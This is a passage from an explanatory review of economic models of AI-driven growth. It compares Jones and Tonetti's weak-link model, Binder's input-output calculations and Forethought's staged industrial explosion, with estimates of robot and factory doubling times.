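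This is why Trammell and Korinek think that automating production is a more reliable way to raise growth than automating research. With a return of a third, and if production still needed people, automated research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. It could still cause a large temporary burst. They estimate that if AI were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The number of virtual researchers that chips could run had been doubling about every ten months. A burst of research could also lead sooner to machines that automate production.

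The return to research may be much higher in some fields. In semiconductors it is about five, assuming the industry gained nothing from discoveries made elsewhere, and estimates for AI software are above one. With returns this high, automated research could cause explosive growth even if people still did the production. Trammell and Korinek also give reasons for doubt. Research may depend on experiments that must be done one after another, or on information that comes only from real production. Companies may also invest less in inventions that rivals would replace almost immediately.

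Their review gives another argument that full automation will come eventually even if robots never get cheaper. In an economy with steady technological progress, wages keep rising. A robot that can do every job but costs too much today will at some point cost less than the workers it replaces. The argument doesn't establish when this will happen, and it assumes that someone can build such a robot at some price.

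Current data shows no sign of the change. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus looked for effects that should precede it, such as faster growth or a sharp rise in the share of capital that goes into information technology, and did not find them. Work in progress by one of the review's authors extends his tests to 2025 with the same result, and finds little evidence of a growth explosion starting in the supply chains for robots and computers. Trammell and Korinek point out that if research is automated first, there may be almost no warning in the economic data.

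### Robots that are close substitutes for workers

*Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, a 2018 International Monetary Fund working paper by Berg, Buffie and Zanna, predicts a much smaller boom from robots in most cases. Its model has robots, human workers and traditional capital such as buildings and conventional machines. Robots compete with workers in every task, but are imperfect substitutes for them in most of the simulations. Better robots raise output for a long time, and then growth stops.

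In three of their simulations, output ends up 47%, 71% and 202% higher than at the start. Even the largest gain, if it took fifty years, would add only about 2.2% a year to growth. Real wages usually fall, often for 20 to 50 years or more, before they rise above their original level.

Growth stops because each extra robot earns less as robots become more numerous relative to human workers. Owners in this model invest until the yearly return on a machine falls to 11% of its price, which is 5% for wear and 6% to compensate them for waiting. Every simulation here uses an elasticity of substitution of at least 2.5. Any elasticity above one keeps the return on robots from falling to zero, but the return can still fall below 11%, so growth can still stop. Trammell and Korinek reach more dramatic results with imperfect substitutes because they assume machines are productive enough that investing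 in more of them stays worthwhile.

The simulations also show how much robots depend on other capital. The 71% rise in output comes from tripling the productivity of robots. If the stock of buildings and conventional machines could not grow, the same improvement would raise output by only 21%. Most of the gain comes from a second round of investment, in which more robots make factories more profitable and more factories increase the demand for robots. This fits Davidson and Hadshar's view that the factories have to double along with the robots.

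When Berg and colleagues make robots perfect substitutes for workers, growth continues forever instead of reaching a limit, while real wages end up 13.4% lower. Their equations and parameter values imply slow growth of about 1% a year, or 2.2% if owners can add machines without extra installation costs.

Growth is slow because the robots in this simulation are not very productive. Without installation costs, each unit of capital, robots included, produces about 0.15 units of output a year, compared with 0.5 in the example at the start of this section. Owners reinvest a little under half of that output, and because 5% of the capital wears out each year, little is left for growth. In the same equations, robots ten times as productive would raise growth to about 29% a year.

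## Jones and Tonetti's model of tasks left unautomated

In Hanson's model, the economy grows fast only once machines can do nearly any job. The strongest economic case for slow growth concerns the period before that, when machines do most tasks and people do the rest. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, model this period in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). They conclude that weak links would hold growth back for decades, even if machines improved quickly.

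The idea comes from Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory of economic development. The theory is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, regardless of how good the shuttle's other parts were.

### How weak links limit output

In the model, total output Y depends on the output of many tasks:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Either a worker or a machine can do a task, and companies use whichever is cheaper. Workers and machines are therefore perfect substitutes within a task, but tasks are poor substitutes for each other.

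With two tasks and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If both tasks have an output of 2, total output is 1. Raising the first task's output to 200 brings the total to 1.98, and no further increase can bring it above 2.

Jones and Tonetti use this to work out what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of all costs, output is multiplied by

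(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by 2% if the elasticity were 0.5. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work makes up half of all labour, or a third of GDP. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, infinitely productive AI in all cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. In a later article, Jones put cognitive labour at half of all inputs and got a gain of 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). That figure fits an elasticity of 0.2.

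The results depend heavily on this number. At an elasticity of 0.7, the same advance in a third of the economy would multiply output by 2.6. Jones and Tonetti take 0.3 from a review of studies that measured how easily capital replaces labour, and they cite newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat all these estimates as upper limits because they also include the effect of companies handing whole tasks over to machines.

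Jones and Tonetti also point to computers. Chips have 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. This is good evidence that the elasticity is below one, though it doesn't show whether the value is 0.3 or 0.7.

### Cost disease

The theory builds on *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which treats AI as a further stage of automation and explains its limits with Baumol's cost disease. When the output of one task grows faster than the economy, its price falls by more than its quantity rises, so its share of spending shrinks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, a task whose output doubles relative to the total loses half its share, and at 0.3 it loses 80%. Machines that keep improving at the same tasks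 therefore add less and less to growth, which slows towards the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks.

Automating new tasks has the opposite effect, because it moves spending from people to machines. The two effects have roughly offset each other in the United States, where capital's share of business income was 35% in 1950, 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023.

As Jones and Tonetti describe it, the 2019 model held the productivity of people and machines at each task constant and took the pace of automation as given. In that model, bottlenecks could restrain growth, but growth could also become explosive if AI automated all production of goods and ideas. To say which outcome is more likely, and when it might happen, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast automation had progressed.

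### Measuring past automation

No official statistics record what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it, after considering hiring research assistants to search the literature. The tool listed tasks that people could in principle do and that were essential to an industry both in 1950 and today. It then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade, and Jones and Tonetti averaged the estimates.

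For American private business as a whole, the automated share was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. From these shares and official productivity data, Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, even if machines had improved just as much at the tasks they already did.

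Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement", and in a disclaimer in the January version of the paper, they named it as the key weak link in their results. According to the March version, if the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The historical record would then provide little evidence that automation drove growth.

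### The simulated future

The second half of the paper projects this process forward. Better machines take over more tasks and raise output, which pays for more research that improves the machines again. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel. It speeds up growth, but the tasks that people still do slow it down.

Other writers usually quote the January version's numbers. If AI continues the historical pattern, output is 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. In the March version, the gain by 2060 is 13%. Charts in Jones's slides for a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), appear to show a gain of 15%. The estimated gain by 2060 has therefore stayed below 20% through two revisions.

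The long-run result has changed more between versions. In the main case, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and growth settles at Φn/(1−Φ). Here n is population growth, set at 1% a year, and Φ measures how strongly extra output leads to further output through research and automation. In the March version Φ is 0.95, which gives long-run growth of 19% a year, but the economy approaches that rate so slowly that growth is only about 2.5% in 2075. With Φ at 0.90 the long-run rate would be 9%, and at 0.98 it would be 49%. If Φ is above one, as it was in the January version, growth accelerates without limit.

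Jones and Tonetti also simulate two other outcomes. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth settles at 0.5% a year, which is their guess for how fast people get better at a task. But if the historical pattern continues, all three paths look the same for the next 75 years.

A second set of simulations lets all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In the May slides, growth reaches 13% by 2040, enough to double output in a little over five years. This version starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the actual trend, so its dates are best read as years after growth breaks from its trend, if it does.

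Two features of the simulations hold growth down independently of weak links. Owners always invest 20% of output, and capital at the start is worth 2.5 years of output. With 5% of capital wearing out each year, the growth formula sA − d gives 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year, even if production needed no workers. Reinvesting half of output would give 15%.

The model also has only one kind of output, which people can consume, invest or use for research. A shortage of kindergarten teachers therefore reduces the supply of excavators. This simplification is reasonable for studying GDP but a serious defect for studying an industrial explosion, because factories could in principle multiply while teaching stayed as productive as it is now.

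### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu gave a much lower forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, or less than 1% in total. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year.

Binder criticises an estimate of about 1% of GDP by a Nobel laureate, evidently Acemoglu, for essentially assuming that AI stays at its 2023 capabilities for ten years. If so, the estimate may fairly describe what chatbots of that period could do for office work, but it doesn't apply to an economy in which AI can run factories. Jones and Tonetti pose a more serious challenge to the hypothesis because they let machines improve and take over new tasks.

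### One task in twenty

Binder's reply to weak links is that workers freed from automated tasks can do the remaining ones. This reply does not depend on the elasticity. If all the workers move to the last twentieth of the work, the output of those tasks rises twentyfold. If machines also raise the output of all other tasks twentyfold, total output rises by the same factor.

This seems to contradict Jones and Tonetti, who calculate that infinitely productive machines in 95% of tasks would raise output by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), which is only 3.6 when the elasticity σ is 0.3. The results differ because their calculation assumes that nobody changes jobs. If people had been doing all the tasks and then moved to the last 5%, output in the same model would rise by another factor of 20, to 72 times its starting level. In the full simulations workers do move, but growth is slow because machines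 free them slowly.

If people must still do a share h of the work they now do for each unit of output, output can grow by a factor of 1/h before the number of workers limits it.

| Share of present human work that still needs people | Possible growth in output | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 1 |
| 20% | 5-fold | 2.3 |
| 10% | 10-fold | 3.3 |
| 5% | 20-fold | 4.3 |
| 1% | 100-fold | 6.6 |

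If output doubles every year, labour becomes scarce again after a little over four years in the 5% case. After that, output can keep doubling every year only if the share of work that needs people halves every year. That is about 40 times the past rate of automation that Jones and Tonetti measured. Binder expects people to have worked out how to automate the last tasks by then, but he gives no calculation.

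Workers would also have to change jobs quickly. In a country with 100 million workers, 5 million would be doing the remaining work at the start. With annual doubling, that work would need 10 million people after one year, 20 million after two, 40 million after three and 80 million after four. In the fourth year, 40 million people would have to switch to it. If the work took four years to learn, most of them would have to begin training before machines had replaced them.

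If the country could instead retrain only 5 million people a year, output would still double in the first year, but growth would then slow, and the full twentyfold increase would take 19 years. That averages about 17% a year, which is far slower than Binder's estimate but many times faster than rich economies grow today. Slow retraining is therefore a good reason to doubt that output would double every year, but growth could still be rapid.

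The location of the remaining work may be a bigger problem. If it were all in one industry, people could move there. If it were scattered through every supply chain, each new mine and mill would need a few people on site, often with different skills. If machines took over 95% of the work at a mine with 40 workers, the rest would fill two jobs. But if the mine needed an electrician and a mechanic on each of three shifts, it would employ six people. The same workforce could then staff about 7 times as many mines, rather than 20 times as many. For some of these jobs, remote control would let one specialist serve many sites.

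Whether the remaining tasks matter depends on what they are. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably do for several more decades are calming a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sports. Only the rewiring is clearly part of building a factory. Binder argues that an industrial economy can grow just as fast whether or not machines can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. This is right for physical output, as long as there are enough electricians. A small share of the inputs can be the hardest to replace, as with the imported parts in NASA's lunar design.

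### Can machines learn the last tasks in time?

In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation speeds up because research improves machines. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models a more direct link between growth and automation. Doing a task produces data, such as recordings of people's daily work, and AI trained on this data gets better at the task. Companies automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker. More output produces more data, so the share of tasks that are automated rises as the economy grows.

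This gives some support to Binder's expectation. If millions of displaced workers moved into the last human tasks, they would produce much more data on those tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's words, labour "trains its own replacement".

How far automation goes depends on the elasticity σ and on η, which governs the returns to data. If each task learns only from its own data, the economy becomes fully automated in the long run when σ is no greater than 1/η. Weak links favor full automation because a scarce task attracts more work and so produces more data. When σ is greater than 1/η, companies may keep putting capital into the tasks where they already have the most data, and some tasks may never be automated. If data from one task also improves AI at related tasks, and chains of these spillovers connect the whole economy, full automation follows in the long run for any σ.

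Automating the last tasks takes a long time in Jones and Tonetti's model. With a fixed amount of capital, the share of tasks that people do declines as a power law in time. If the share were proportional to 1/t, for example, it would halve between years 10 and 20, again by year 40, and again by year 80. People would keep some tasks that machines could do, because people would be cheaper.

Farboodi and colleagues find that when the economy can also accumulate capital, as it would in an industrial explosion, growth becomes infinite in finite time, even if tasks are strong complements and extra data brings sharply diminishing returns. This result is theoretical and doesn't predict a date. The model also allows for a long intermediate period in which a core of data-rich industries automates quickly while the rest of the economy still depends on people. Software could be in that core, with construction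 and machine repair outside it.

Rare tasks are also less profitable to automate, because a company has fewer uses over which to spread the fixed cost of training an AI. *AI and Scale* (2026), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, finds that scale explains about 63% of the variation between tasks in how well AI competes with workers. It projects that by 2035 computer vision will spread to 23% of firms, which employ 60% of workers, so most of the firms left out are small. Repairing one unusual machine is likewise too rare a job to justify training an AI for it, unless a general-purpose AI can learn the job without costly extra training.

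### Where the two sides disagree

Full automation causes explosive growth in Jones and Tonetti's own simulations. They disagree with Binder about whether machines will ever do every task that production needs, and if so, when.

Binder assumes AI that can do all cognitive work, and argues that machines would then become able to do the remaining tasks at roughly the same time. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from the past century, in which machines took over one task after another. They assume this will continue, either at the past pace or at the computer industry's pace. Past automation came from machines built for particular jobs, so we can infer little from it about a machine that could learn any job. But Binder does not establish that such a machine is coming.

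The blogger Bayesian Investor reaches a similar conclusion in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones. He expects robots to match a typical human at general physical labour around 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He reads Jones's slower scenario as implying that such robots arrive in the 2040s or later, and he thinks this difference in timing explains nearly all of their disagreement about growth. His early date relies on the claim that AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests will carry over to physical work, but he gives little support for it.

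*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts' growth forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. A forecaster could expect AI to match people at cognitive work soon and still think it will take decades before robots wire buildings and repair machine tools everywhere.

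Jones's example of such a delay is the self-driving car. In 2005, robot cars completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency, but more than twenty years later most cars still have human drivers.

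## Forethought's three stages: directed workers, robot factories, nanotechnology

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth is slower because some tasks still require human labor. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, said in a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that human workers could help start an industrial explosion, with AI directing their physical work until there are enough robots to take over. Two years later, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar worked out a similar sequence in their Forethought note.

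Shulman's scenario begins when AI systems already do research better than people. They could immediately run any machine that accepts electronic commands, but few such machines exist. When Shulman made this argument, manufacturers produced only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, and good ones cost about $50,000. Robot hands would be especially scarce because companies make very few, partly for lack of software to control them.

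Shulman would therefore convert the car industry, as the United States converted its civilian factories during the Second World War. The industry makes more than 60 million cars a year, and it could instead make a billion human-sized robots with roughly the same total mass. But at the industry's revenue of about $2 trillion, a billion robots would have to sell for $2,000 each. Shulman expects mass production and cheap cognitive work to cut the cost of robots at least tenfold, to about $5,000. At that price, the same revenue would pay for only 400 million robots a year.

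People would do the manual work in the meantime. An untrained worker would wear a smartphone on a headset, and AI would watch and explain what to do next. Once robots do more manual work than people, Shulman expects the number of robots to double in less than a year, and later in months. He said in 2024, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, that he thought a transition of this kind was more likely than not to begin within 20 years.

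### Why it would start later than the intelligence explosion

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers in autonomous factories, and eventually very small machines do the building. They call their note rough and express limited confidence in its methods.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to trail the intelligence explosion partly because data on physical work is scarce and robots take years to mass-produce. They also expect robots to improve more slowly than AI. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. Together, these trends double the AI work a dollar buys about every eight months. For robots, they think efficiency takes one to four years to double. They base this on Goldman Sachs estimates that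 robot costs recently fell 40% a year, after an earlier forecast of 15–20%. The 40% fall may reflect little technical progress, since prices often fall quickly when a company moves from prototypes to regular production.

Some readers thought that a superintelligent AI would skip clumsy robots. In the comments on the LessWrong version of Forethought's note, one of the authors replied that the analysis assumes AI only as capable as the best humans. The author also accepted that development might skip the robot stage and go straight to nanotechnology or small-scale biotechnology.

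### Ten times the output from human workers

In the first stage, AI monitors workers through cameras and microphones and advises each of them in real time. It also uses the data to improve factory processes and to coordinate large projects. None of this requires better robots, so the stage could begin early, although regulation and workers' willingness to cooperate would affect its pace. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it would raise physical output about tenfold, through three changes:

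- Workers become twice as productive. Two studies of mostly manual jobs imply that a worker three standard deviations above average, roughly the best in a thousand, produces 1.6 to 1.9 times the average.
- Companies become three times as productive through better planning and organisation. Three papers imply that a company two standard deviations above average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive.
- Twice as many people do manual work, because AI has taken over office jobs.

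Multiplying these gains gives 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10. But multiplying them is valid only if they are independent and nothing else runs short. The gains for workers and companies overlap, since some companies are more productive because they have better workers, and good planning also raises each worker's output.

The extra workers would also need machines. Suppose output depends on labour with an exponent of two-thirds, as in the production function used to explain Hanson's model. If the stock of machines stays the same, twice as many workers, each twice as productive, raise output 2.5-fold. A threefold gain from better organisation brings the total to 7.6-fold. The lowest estimate of the gap between companies would instead give 4.3-fold, before any correction for overlap. More night shifts would help only where machines now stand idle at night. Shulman reaches a similar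 gain of five to ten times by supposing that workers everywhere become as productive as those in rich countries, but he says this ignores the time needed to build their tools.

The number of manual workers could plausibly double in a rich country where most people work in offices and services, but not in the whole world, where manual workers already outnumber office workers.

Advice also probably cannot close most of the gap between companies. Weak companies can already hire consultants, or managers from stronger rivals, yet the gap persists. AI would make advice far cheaper and could check whether anyone followed it, so it would probably achieve more than consultants do. But strong companies also have better machines, suppliers and products. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this by counting a gain of two standard deviations for companies instead of three, based on a guess about how much the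 equipment matters.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of Forethought's note relayed David Manheim's objection that the estimate might be too low. It assumes that productivity follows a normal distribution, while the best workers may be many times better than average. The note's sources disagree about this. Another study it cites measures performance in dollars and puts a worker three standard deviations up at 25 times the median. For bricklaying or assembly, the smaller spread seems more likely, because nobody can move their hands 25 times as fast as a colleague.

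A tenfold gain amounts to 3.3 doublings. If it took five years, output would double every year and a half, which is close to many estimates for robots. Even a fourfold gain would be enormous by historical standards. But the gain would happen only once, and further growth would depend on replacing the workers.

### How soon robots and factories could double

The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar ask how long a doubling would take with today's physical technology, if AI could control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

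One of their estimates comes from American manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value added in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. Value added is the value of a company's output minus what it buys from other companies. If manufacturers put all their value added into new factories and machines, they would produce as much capital as they already have in 5.4/2.6, or about 2.1, years. The note mistakenly gives the dollar figures in billions, but this doesn't change the ratio.

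Davidson and Hadshar then suppose that AI makes factories two to four times as productive, which brings the doubling time to a year or less. They acknowledge that the calculation leaves out the cost of human labour, roughly half of the total, but think that running factories day and night would more than make up for it. That gain is probably smaller than it sounds, because steelworks, chemical plants and chip factories already run at night. Without the boost from AI, the figures support a doubling time of two years instead of one. The boost rests on the same evidence about workers and companies as the tenfold gain.

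The calculation also leaves out mines, power stations and other suppliers outside manufacturing, whose capital would have to double too. Binder's calculation from industry accounts is designed to include them.

Construction time matters as well. In the growth formula, 2.6/5.4 corresponds to A = 0.48, meaning that each dollar of capital produces 48 cents of new capital a year. Suppose that L years pass between paying for a factory and using it. The factories that open today are then the ones that owners paid for L years ago, when the economy was smaller. If owners reinvest everything and nothing wears out, the growth rate g satisfies

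g = A × e^(−gL).

| Delay before a factory is in use | Doubling time with current productivity | Doubling time if AI triples productivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 years | 0.5 years |
| One year | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |
| Two years | 2.5 years | 1.3 years |

A doubling time of one year therefore requires both a large gain from AI and factories that take no more than about a year to build. Davidson and Hadshar point out that companies have built very ambitious factories in under a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Tesla's plant in Shanghai, which took ten months.

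Mines take longer. One commenter on the LessWrong version of Forethought's note gave typical times of more than ten years for exploration and feasibility studies, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction. A co-author replied that a three-year construction time does not rule out annual doubling, because owners could build eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. This is correct, but the owners would have to start building the mines three years before there was demand for the ore.

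The author also conceded that the estimates assume full reinvestment, and that doublings would take five times as long if owners reinvested only 20% of output, as people do today. Wear on equipment would make the difference even larger.

### A robot that earns $240,000 a year

In their other estimate, Davidson and Hadshar imagine humanoid robots that can do any manual job. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do work worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

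They then lengthen this estimate for two reasons. First, as with Binder's $30,000 robot, the price includes only a small charge for the factory. If manufacturers normally spread a factory's cost over ten years, but the number of robots has to double in one, the factory cost per robot rises tenfold. Second, a five-month doubling would require building factories in weeks instead of one to two years, which would be very expensive, if possible at all.

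The time a robot needs to earn the full cost of its replacement depends on how much of its $100,000 price pays for factories and equipment. It needs about 13 months if that share is a fifth, and two years if it is the entire price. Both figures fall within Davidson and Hadshar's adjusted range of one to two years. They then halve the robot's cost because AI would replace the engineers and managers, which reduces their estimate to about a year or less.

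The $240,000 figure is based on today's wages, and a large supply of robots would drive down what each one earns. The calculation is therefore more accurate for the first robots than for later ones, when robots are plentiful. Davidson and Hadshar give it less weight than the manufacturing figures.

Some commenters on the LessWrong version of Forethought's note based their estimates on energy instead of money. One estimated that making a kilogram of machinery takes about 100 megajoules, and that machinery handles between 1 and 10 watts per kilogram. At 10 watts, a machine handles enough energy to make its own mass in new machinery in about four months, and at 1 watt in about three years. Another commenter argued that a solar-powered factory could not double in less than a year, because a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy used to make it. In his 2024 interview with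 80,000 Hours, however, Shulman cited studies in which thin-film panels in equatorial deserts generate that much energy in about eight months. Other power plants could also supply energy early on, but in the long run the panels would have to power the mines and factories as well as the production of their own replacements.

Davidson and Hadshar give inconsistent estimates of how long the first doubling takes. The main text of the Forethought note says "on the order of a year". The appendix ends with "on the order of a few years", directly after several reasons to expect faster growth, such as converting existing factories. Over ten years, annual doubling multiplies output a thousandfold, while doubling every three years multiplies it by ten. Their manufacturing figures, with a realistic delay for construction, suggest one to two and a half years, which puts the one-year estimate at the optimistic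 end.

All of these doubling times depend on the assumption that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies, and they do not measure how likely that is. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, and the person who shared the episode on the Effective Altruism Forum made the same point about Binder's analyses.

### A gradual start

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the growth to begin slowly. They see control and cost as the two main obstacles to useful general-purpose robots. In 2025 they compared these robots' dexterity to an extremely drunk person's. They expect better AI to solve the control problem and mass production to lower the cost. Until then, people would have to build the robots, while AI did the design and managed the work.

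A fast-growing sector that starts small also takes time to raise overall growth. Suppose automated factories make up 1% of industry and double every two and a half years, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy example, while the rest grows at 3% a year. At first, total growth barely rises above 3%, and the automated factories take more than 18 years to reach half of industry. If they doubled every year, they would take about seven years.

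Investors could shorten this period by moving money out of other industries. In another of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, a $100,000 robot does a job that pays a person $50,000 a year, but works five times as many hours. After $25,000 a year for electricity, computing and maintenance, it returns about 200% a year. With returns that high, investors would not wait for the robots to pay for their own expansion, and growth would be limited by how quickly factories could make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar also expect companies to convert existing factories first, as Shulman suggests for car plants, and to need new buildings only later.

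### Tiny machines and living things

Davidson and Hadshar expect that machines of ordinary size will eventually reach a limit on how fast they can build one another. Smaller machines could exceed that limit, partly because their parts have less distance to travel, an effect Feynman used in his design. They also have more surface for their volume (ten times as much for a cube a tenth as wide), so they can take in material faster for each gram of machine.

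In this third stage, machines working at very small scales would make a wide range of products. In Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill call this atomically precise manufacturing and discuss the case for doubling every week. Shulman is more cautious. He thinks such machines may be possible but prefers not to rely on them, because scientists dispute whether the chemistry would work.

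Without a working example, estimates of the speed come from living things.

| Organism | Doubling time in ideal conditions | What it lives on |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing bacteria | 10–60 minutes | Ready-made food |
| Cyanobacteria | 12–24 hours | Sunlight, air, water and minerals |
| Duckweed | About 2 days | Sunlight, air, water and minerals |
| Fruit flies | 1–7 days | Ready-made food |
| Rats | About 6 weeks | Ready-made food |

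The shortest doubling time for fruit flies comes from a simple calculation in the Forethought note. A female can lay 100 eggs a day, and the eggs become adults in seven days, so one pair can become 202 flies in eight days. That is a doubling time of just over a day.

Fruit flies show that an object with a brain, senses and limbs can copy itself within days, but this doesn't establish that a factory can, because flies get their materials in a convenient form. Their food already contains amino acids and other finished components, much as von Neumann's machine is supplied with spare parts. One commenter on the LessWrong version of Forethought's note estimated that, for this reason, building an animal takes about 1 megajoule per kilogram, a hundredth of the figure for machinery.

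Duckweed is a partial answer to this objection, because it makes its own components from simple materials in about two days. But it has no brain or limbs, and it only makes more duckweed. An industrial system would also have to make excavators, steel and computer chips.

Davidson and Hadshar accept that fruit flies may be too weak and simple to rebuild an economy, and offer rats as a more conservative comparison. Rats are stronger and cleverer, but they too eat ready-made food and make only more rats. Shulman adds that every animal's brain grows with different connections, so nobody can copy a trained AI into it, whereas a new chip can run existing software immediately.

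The note treats the biological figures as an upper limit on speed, and a commenter asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design. One author agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term. Engineers might design faster reproduction than evolution did, or they might find that any machine able to rebuild an economy has to reproduce more slowly than a fly.

Another commenter proposed using the flies as building material. A thousand one-milligram engineered insects, doubling every two days, would weigh as much as 10 billion 100-kilogram robots after 100 days. They would then merge into larger bodies through something like metamorphosis. The author replied that metamorphosis transforms a single animal and is not known to combine millions of them. Larger and more sophisticated animals also reproduce more slowly, and it was unclear how AI would instruct the resulting creatures.

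A single tiny machine loses heat easily, but much of that advantage disappears when many work close together, because a large pile can lose heat only through its outer surface.

Very fast growth would soon run into limits on Earth. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a hundredfold increase in energy use through solar power with present designs would require about 20 billion tonnes of copper. Known and estimated deposits hold about 6.6 billion tonnes. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect miners to extract poorer ores or engineers to find substitutes, as has usually happened when materials became scarce.

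But a hundredfold increase is fewer than seven doublings. Miners and engineers would have almost seven years to solve the problem if industry doubled every year, but less than seven weeks if it doubled every week. Earth receives about 10,000 times as much energy from sunlight as people currently use, so energy use could double 13 times before exceeding that supply.

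## Binder's calculation from US industry accounts

Binder's calculation, in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, covers the whole supply chain, including the mines, power stations and builders that Davidson and Hadshar's manufacturing figures leave out. He assumes current American production methods and replaces only the workers.

Binder's data come from input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this kind of table in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the tables to study how fast industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. The Census Bureau now surveys businesses every five years, and the tables take years to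 build, so the most recent detailed set covers 2017.

### An economy with two industries

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, and has no workers to pay. Making a dollar of steel uses up $0.20 of steel, and making a dollar of machines uses up $0.40 of steel. A steel mill also needs $0.80 of machines for each dollar of steel it makes per year, and a machine factory needs $0.60 of machines for each dollar of its yearly output. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

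The factories use $40 of steel to make $100 of machines in a year. The mills have to make $50 of steel, because they use a fifth of it themselves. At that level of output, the mills need $40 of machines and the factories need $60. A stock of $100 of machines therefore produces $100 of new machines a year. Worn-out machines take $10 of these to replace and the other $90 add to the stock, so the economy grows at 0.9 per year and doubles in about nine months.

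The same calculation in symbols, with S for steel output, M for machine output and g for the growth rate, is

S = 0.2S + 0.4M

M = (g + 0.1) × (0.8S + 0.6M).

The first equation gives S = 0.5M. Putting this into the second gives M = (g + 0.1) × M, so g = 0.9.

This is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests all its output. John von Neumann, who also developed the theory of self-reproducing automata, worked out how to calculate it. The calculation also gives the proportions between industries needed to grow at this rate, which here are $1 of steel for every $2 of machines. An economy that starts with too few steel mills has to build more before it can grow at the full rate.

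Counting only the machine factories would overstate growth because it leaves out the steel mills. The factories need $0.60 of machines to make $1 of machines a year, which would suggest a growth rate of 1/0.6 − 0.1, or 1.57, and a doubling time of about five months. Real mills also need ore, electricity and roads, each of which requires its own capital.

### From two industries to 398

Binder does the same calculation for 398 industries. The input-output tables give the materials each one uses. Accounts from the Bureau of Economic Analysis give the equipment and buildings that industries own, divided into about 60 types such as trucks, computers and warehouses, and how fast they lose value. Equipment typically loses 10–20% a year and buildings 2–4%. Binder adds roads, water systems and public power plants, which the private accounts omit, and this raises the total capital stock from about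 $27 trillion to $34 trillion. A computer then finds the only growth rate and set of proportions at which every industry produces just enough for all the others.

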